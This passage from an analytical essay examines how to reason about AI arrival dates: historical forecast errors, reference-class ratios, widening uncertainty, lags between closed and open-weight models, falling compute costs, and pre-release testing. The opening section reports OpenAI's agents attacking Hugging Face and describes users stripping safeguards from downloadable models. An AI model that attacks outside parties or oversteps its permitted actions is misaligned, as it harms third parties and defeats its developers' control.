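### Slowing down on purpose

Companies or governments might also choose to slow AI development. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress to be "increasingly" limited by how confident developers are that they can monitor their models. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies agree on shared safety standards.

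OpenAI has tried this briefly. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during the summer, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but they used more on other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Restricting one dangerous model may therefore delay that model much more than it slows AI research as a whole.

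## What do past errors justify believing about the date?

Someone who knows that AI forecasts are often wrong still has to decide how to treat the next one. She could give bold forecasts less weight because so many have failed, move every date earlier because most of the recent errors put the date too late, or keep the dates but be less sure of them. She could also prepare for dangerous abilities without trying to predict when they will arrive.

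### Discounting bold forecasts

People have been making failed predictions about AI for decades. In 1962 the statistician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be tackling the most difficult problems in science by 1978. By 1970 he was predicting a machine more intelligent than any person in 1994, give or take ten years.

Muehlhauser checked the original sources for these and many other forecasts and found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that people often exaggerate it. For example, Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", but he expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical work and face-to-face service. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting human-level AI within eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong.

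A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence of what the field believed. Of those surveyed, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. So even near the peak of the hype, almost three-quarters thought it would take more than 20 years.

Collections of individual forecasts are harder to interpret. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed one and found that more than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Experts' dates were much like everyone else's. Muehlhauser examined a later version with 65 forecasts, of which 23 came from one person's interviews in 2011 and 2012 and 18 from a close-knit group of futurists. Only five came from the first AI scientists, so the collection provides little evidence of how AI researchers in general have erred.

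Some recent bold claims have also done badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five claims by August, and only the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site picks the most prominent claims, and one success in five is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to over 70%. Brooks's fixed list of car forecasts is stronger evidence, though it covers only one technology.

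Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a narrower kind of discounting. They consider AI a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread because organisations are slow to change how they work. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden economic change, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a laboratory will soon find an attack on a cipher, since no organisation has to adopt anything first.

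Discounting a prediction also can't show that AI will arrive late. If an executive would promise human-level AI within two years whatever he believed, his promise carries no information about the date. A listener should keep the estimate she had before he spoke, and would need some other reason to move it later.

The best early sceptics had such reasons. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the AI methods of the day in a 1965 report for RAND, and Muehlhauser judges that he was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple job of its own. That is a fair description of a neural network. But an objection to a method no longer applies when the method changes, and Dreyfus's report would have given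 a reader in 2016 no reason to expect AlphaGo.

### Moving every date earlier

Most errors since 2021 have instead been underestimates. In March 2025, Todd argued in an article that artificial general intelligence had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company leaders' hype. By his own later count, about three of the article's figures for 2026 were on track and three or four were too low. Even the AI 2027 scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then.

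These errors justify moving today's dates earlier only if they had a common cause, the cause is still at work, and forecasters have not yet allowed for it. One possible cause is that people extrapolate in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially, which Shannon gave in 1963 as the reason predictions are usually too conservative. His general point may be sound, but AI researchers were at their most overoptimistic in those years, so it would have misled anyone who used it to forecast AI at the time.

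Forecasters have probably also adjusted for their past errors already. Todd, for example, says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025. Moving his newer forecasts earlier because of errors in his older ones would count the same evidence twice. Moving forecasts earlier would also have made AI 2027's overall pace less accurate, since progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's speed. The AI Futures Project raised that estimate to about 75% after a preliminary analysis in July 2026, which is still slower than the scenario.

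There is a stronger case for correcting the forecasts of people who have hardly changed their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel underestimated several results in 2025 and 2026, yet most of its members kept roughly the same long-term expectations.

### Correcting by reference class

A forecaster can make the correction explicit. She divides the actual wait by the predicted wait for each past case, then multiplies a new forecast of the wait by the typical ratio.

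Suppose a forecaster in 2026 expects AI to gain an ability in 20 years. Some mathematical tasks took 0.1 to 0.5 times as long as predicted, and correcting by that ratio gives a wait of 2 to 10 years. Some physical tasks took 2 to 4 times as long as predicted, which gives 40 to 80 years. The corrected date could therefore be as early as 2028 or as late as 2106, depending on which past cases the forecaster considers similar.

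The table gives the ratios for six well-known forecasts.

| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer is chess champion | 10 years | 40 years | 4 |
| Hut, 1997: a computer beats the best Go players | 100 years | 19 years | 0.2 |
| Moravec, 1998: multipurpose household robots | 12 years | Over 28 years | Over 2.3 |
| Ghosn, 2013: self-driving cars on sale | 7 years | Over 13 years | Over 1.8 |
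| Brooks, 2018: driverless taxis that stop anywhere within a limited area | At least 14 years | 7 years | 0.5 or less |
| AI researchers, 2024: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 30 years | 21 months | 0.06 |

Dividing the tasks into mental and physical ones doesn't separate the high ratios from the low ones. Chess, a mental task, took four times as long as Simon expected. A driverless taxi service, which requires the physical task of driving, took no more than half as long as Brooks expected, by the standard he conceded in 2025. The forecaster's outlook may matter as much as the task. These forecasts are also famous, and famous forecasts tend to be badly wrong, so a fair sample would probably have ratios closer to 1.

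General scientific ability has no obvious reference class, because it includes calculation, laboratory work and judgement. In spring 2026 the expert panel's conditional median for AI that beats strong professionals at non-physical work was 2050, or 24 years away. Multiplying those 24 years by the mathematics ratio of 0.06 gives late 2027, and multiplying by Simon's ratio of 4 gives 2122. The calculation is useful mainly because a forecaster has to say which past cases she is relying on.

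### Revising before the evidence arrives

A forecaster who expects to change her probability in a particular direction should change it now. Suppose she gives a 30% chance that AI will design and test a new drug without human help by 2035. She also thinks next year's models are equally likely to leave her estimate at 30% or raise it to 50%. Her probability today should be 40%, the average of the two, because 30% leaves out the increase she already considers possible.

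The rule concerns the average change, which can be zero even if most changes go the same way. A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives a good example. Someone rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, which takes 20 rolls on average. If the first roll is anything else, she still expects to need 20 more, so her forecast of the total rises from 20 to 21. If the first roll is a 1, the total is 1. The average change is

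(19/20 × 1) − (1/20 × 19) = 0

Even though she has made no mistake, she will push her forecast back by one roll nearly every time, and occasionally a 1 will come much sooner than she forecast. Just before the 1 appears, she will still forecast it to be 20 rolls away.

If a breakthrough depends on one missing idea, a series of small delays may not be evidence that forecasts were too early, nor a sudden success that they were too late.

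Repeated revisions in the same direction look harder to excuse. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Metaculus users' date for the first general AI fell from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. A user who in 2022 expected another fall should have immediately moved her own date earlier. But the direction is easier to see afterwards. In the 18 months before an AI solved a Millennium problem, Metaculus users moved their date for that event later.

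### Keeping the dates but being less certain

Forecasters have erred in both directions, so it seems natural to keep the median date and widen the range around it. John McCarthy, another founder of AI research, gave an extremely wide range. Muehlhauser quotes a 1977 article in which McCarthy said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take five to 500 years.

Widening a forecast's range greatly raises the probability it assigns to an early arrival, though it can sound like a neutral response to past errors. Suppose a forecaster has a median of 20 years and is 80% sure that the wait will be between 10 and 40 years. If the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, she gives only a 0.5% chance that the ability will arrive within five years. If she widens the 80% range to between 4 and 100 years, keeping the same median, that chance rises to about 13%. The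 chance of a wait longer than 80 years rises by the same amount.

For a government deciding whether to prepare, the increase from 0.5% to 13% may matter more than a ten-year shift in the median. Uncertainty about when dangerous AI will arrive means that it could come early as well as late, so uncertainty alone doesn't show that there is no hurry.

However, forecasters should not widen every range equally. They have predicted results on many benchmarks fairly well a year ahead, so widening those ranges a lot would make the forecasts less useful. They also have some evidence about which capabilities will come first, which they would ignore if they treated all dates as equally uncertain. For example, there are reasons to expect AI to find attacks on ciphers before it can design new pathogens.

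### Acting without a date

If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, distinguishes the easy call that a technology is possible and will matter a great deal from the hard call of when it will arrive. Szilard made the easy call about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he could not have predicted when they would arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people must be able to act on easy calls alone, because by the time anyone knows the date of dangerous AI it may be too late.

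In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that experts are unreliable judges of how far off a breakthrough is. The people with the most knowledge determine when it happens, so someone with average knowledge of the field may have no idea how close it is. Researchers also judge how hard a problem is by the tools they have. When he asked on Twitter how long it took for something at the limit of AI research to become a week's work for one graduate student, the most common answer was five years.

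He also described a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One chose a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them, which was a good choice, since robots still can't do general housework. The other chose a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50 and 60%, and within months a new result reached about 70%.

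A government can't stop forecasting altogether, though, because money spent on defences could be used for other things. Suppose a defence costs $10 billion and would prevent $200 billion of damage if a certain ability arrives by 2035. The defence is worth its cost if the ability has more than a 5% chance of arriving by then. An adviser who says 10% and one who says 60% can agree to pay for it, even though their median dates may be decades apart. An adviser who says 1% would disagree, so the government still has to decide whose probability to believe.

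### Were Wright and Fermi typical?

Yudkowsky supports his argument with cases from aviation and nuclear physics. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

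Only Wright's remark is a forecast of a date, and its wording is uncertain because *If Anyone Builds It* has him saying a thousand years. In both versions, he was a discouraged inventor talking about his own failures. Rutherford and Fermi doubted that the technology was possible at all. Fermi's 90% confidence that it would fail left a 10% chance that it would work, so the result was a surprise of only 3.3 bits. A 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction is reason enough to prepare for one. Yudkowsky believes Fermi said a year later that nuclear power would take fifty years, but says he didn't keep the source.

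The *New York Times* made a much larger error. In October 1903, about ten weeks before the Wrights flew, it published an article, quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*, which suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years. The article based this estimate on how long a bird might need to evolve wings.

People remember these cases because somebody was badly wrong just before a success. An engineer who said in 1850 that flight was fifty years away would have been nearly right, but nobody would retell his story. The stories also leave out mistakes like Good's, in which an expert expected a breakthrough soon and then waited decades.

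Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection. He argued that experts feel equally far from a breakthrough whether it is decades away or almost there, so a listener learns very little from hearing them say "fifty years." He did not argue that "fifty years" usually means two years.

That claim depends on how often experts call an ability distant when it is distant and how often they do so when it is near, and a few famous cases can't settle it. Suppose a listener starts with a 10% chance that an ability will arrive within five years, and experts call distant abilities distant 95% of the time. If they also call 90% of near abilities distant, hearing them say it should lower her estimate only to 9.5%. If they call half of near abilities distant, her estimate should fall to 5.5%. Wright's remark shows that experts sometimes make this mistake, but not how often.

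Surveys of AI researchers are a fairer test, because the organisers recorded the answers in advance. The researchers' estimate that a famous mathematical result was about 30 years away, when it was 21 months away, is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Forecasters did better over a single year, but this doesn't contradict him, since he accepted that people can sometimes make confident predictions one or two years ahead.

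### From a company's laboratory to anyone's computer

Someone who can't predict the date may still get some notice. A new ability usually appears first in a model that only its developer can use, then in a product, and finally in an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) documents the last of these steps for one ability, carrying out long attacks on practice computer networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI made downloadable in November, did about as well on three new networks as Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model from June. Neither completed the hardest network.

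Other estimates of the gap range from three to seven months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best downloadable model 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December, and the best American downloadable model 177 days behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a larger gap in cybersecurity for the leading downloadable model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

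The gap between open and closed models could shrink. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind in the length of task they could complete, but that this length was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla promotes open software, and AISI found in December that the gap in hacking had broadly held since July. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

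These figures start from the release of a closed model, so they leave out its developer's private testing. If testing took three months and the developer warned the government on the first day, the government would have six to ten months before anyone could download a model with the same ability. An organisation that needs seven years to replace its encryption could not finish in that time.

The notice could also be much shorter for a particular discovery. If somebody steals or publishes a finished attack on a cipher, other people can use it without an AI model. The notice could instead be longer, because the gap describes models' performance over many tasks, and an open model that matches a closed one on average might still miss a rare idea.

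### What a $100,000 discovery might cost later

The computing for the attack on HAWK cost about $100,000. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year over five years. At that rate, the same work would cost

$100,000 / 13 ≈ $7,700

after one year, and $100,000 / 13² ≈ $600 after two. The rate differed between fields, so the table also shows the slowest rate they found for games and the fastest for mathematics.

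| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7-fold (games) | $14,300 | $2,000 |
| 13-fold (average) | $7,700 | $600 |
| 19-fold (mathematics) | $5,300 | $280 |

The rate also slows with time. Roodman and Bye found that when AI first reaches a level of performance, the cost of that level falls 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

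The cost of a long search for an attack on a cipher may not fall at any of these rates. Roodman and Bye measured the cost of answering benchmark questions, and they warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. The HAWK attack also took a researcher's time, which does not get 13 times cheaper each year. One reader commented on their article that open-ended work also involves repeated attempts, checking and human approval, so its total cost should fall much more slowly. Another pointed out that AI companies have been losing money, so investors may be partly subsidizing the low prices.

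The $100,000 also covers only a successful attempt. If 9% of attempts on similar problems worked, as with OpenAI's mathematics in October, each success would cost about $1.1 million, including the failures. A government or a large criminal group could pay that now, but a lone attacker would probably have to wait for the cost to fall. He would pay much less if he already knew which cipher had a weakness, because he could skip most of the failures.

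### Testing instead of predicting

A developer that tests every model before release can respond to a new ability without having predicted when it would appear. If the developer adds safeguards whenever a model crosses a capability threshold, it needs much the same procedure whether that happens in 2027 or 2032.

Agreeing on a threshold beforehand may also help people act on a warning. Yudkowsky compared AI to a room filling with smoke. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, 75% of people alone in such a room responded to the smoke, but only 10% did when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, and that no AI result would do this because somebody could always argue that the result was unimportant.

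Katja Grace (2021), who led several of AI Impacts' surveys, disagreed with Yudkowsky. She argued that people often ignore real fire alarms, and that they usually deal with danger by gathering evidence and arguing about it, while a few risk embarrassment by speaking early. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the LessWrong version of her essay, agreed that most dangers come without an alarm but thought this supported Yudkowsky, because alarms are expensive and so exist only where somebody has chosen to install them.

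A capability threshold is a warning level that a company voluntarily sets. It is less dependable if the company can also change it, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its threshold for new biological weapons.

Even when a threshold is fixed, detecting that a model has crossed it depends on the test. A company that runs 100 tries will probably miss an ability that works once in 1,000 tries, but after release, users who together make 10,000 tries are almost certain to succeed at least once. Tests also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought to look for, and a developer that skips them gives no warning. AISI points out that if the model is downloadable, its users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall it.

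Testing before release gave warning of the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December. But every organisation that relies on the affected encryption still has to replace it, which will take many of them years.

Testing can therefore replace a forecast only when the response takes less time than the ability takes to spread. A company can block dangerous requests to its own model within days of a worrying test result. But new encryption, vaccine factories and laboratory inspections take years to put in place, so a government that waits for a worrying result will start them too late. It has to act on an estimate of how likely the ability is to arrive.
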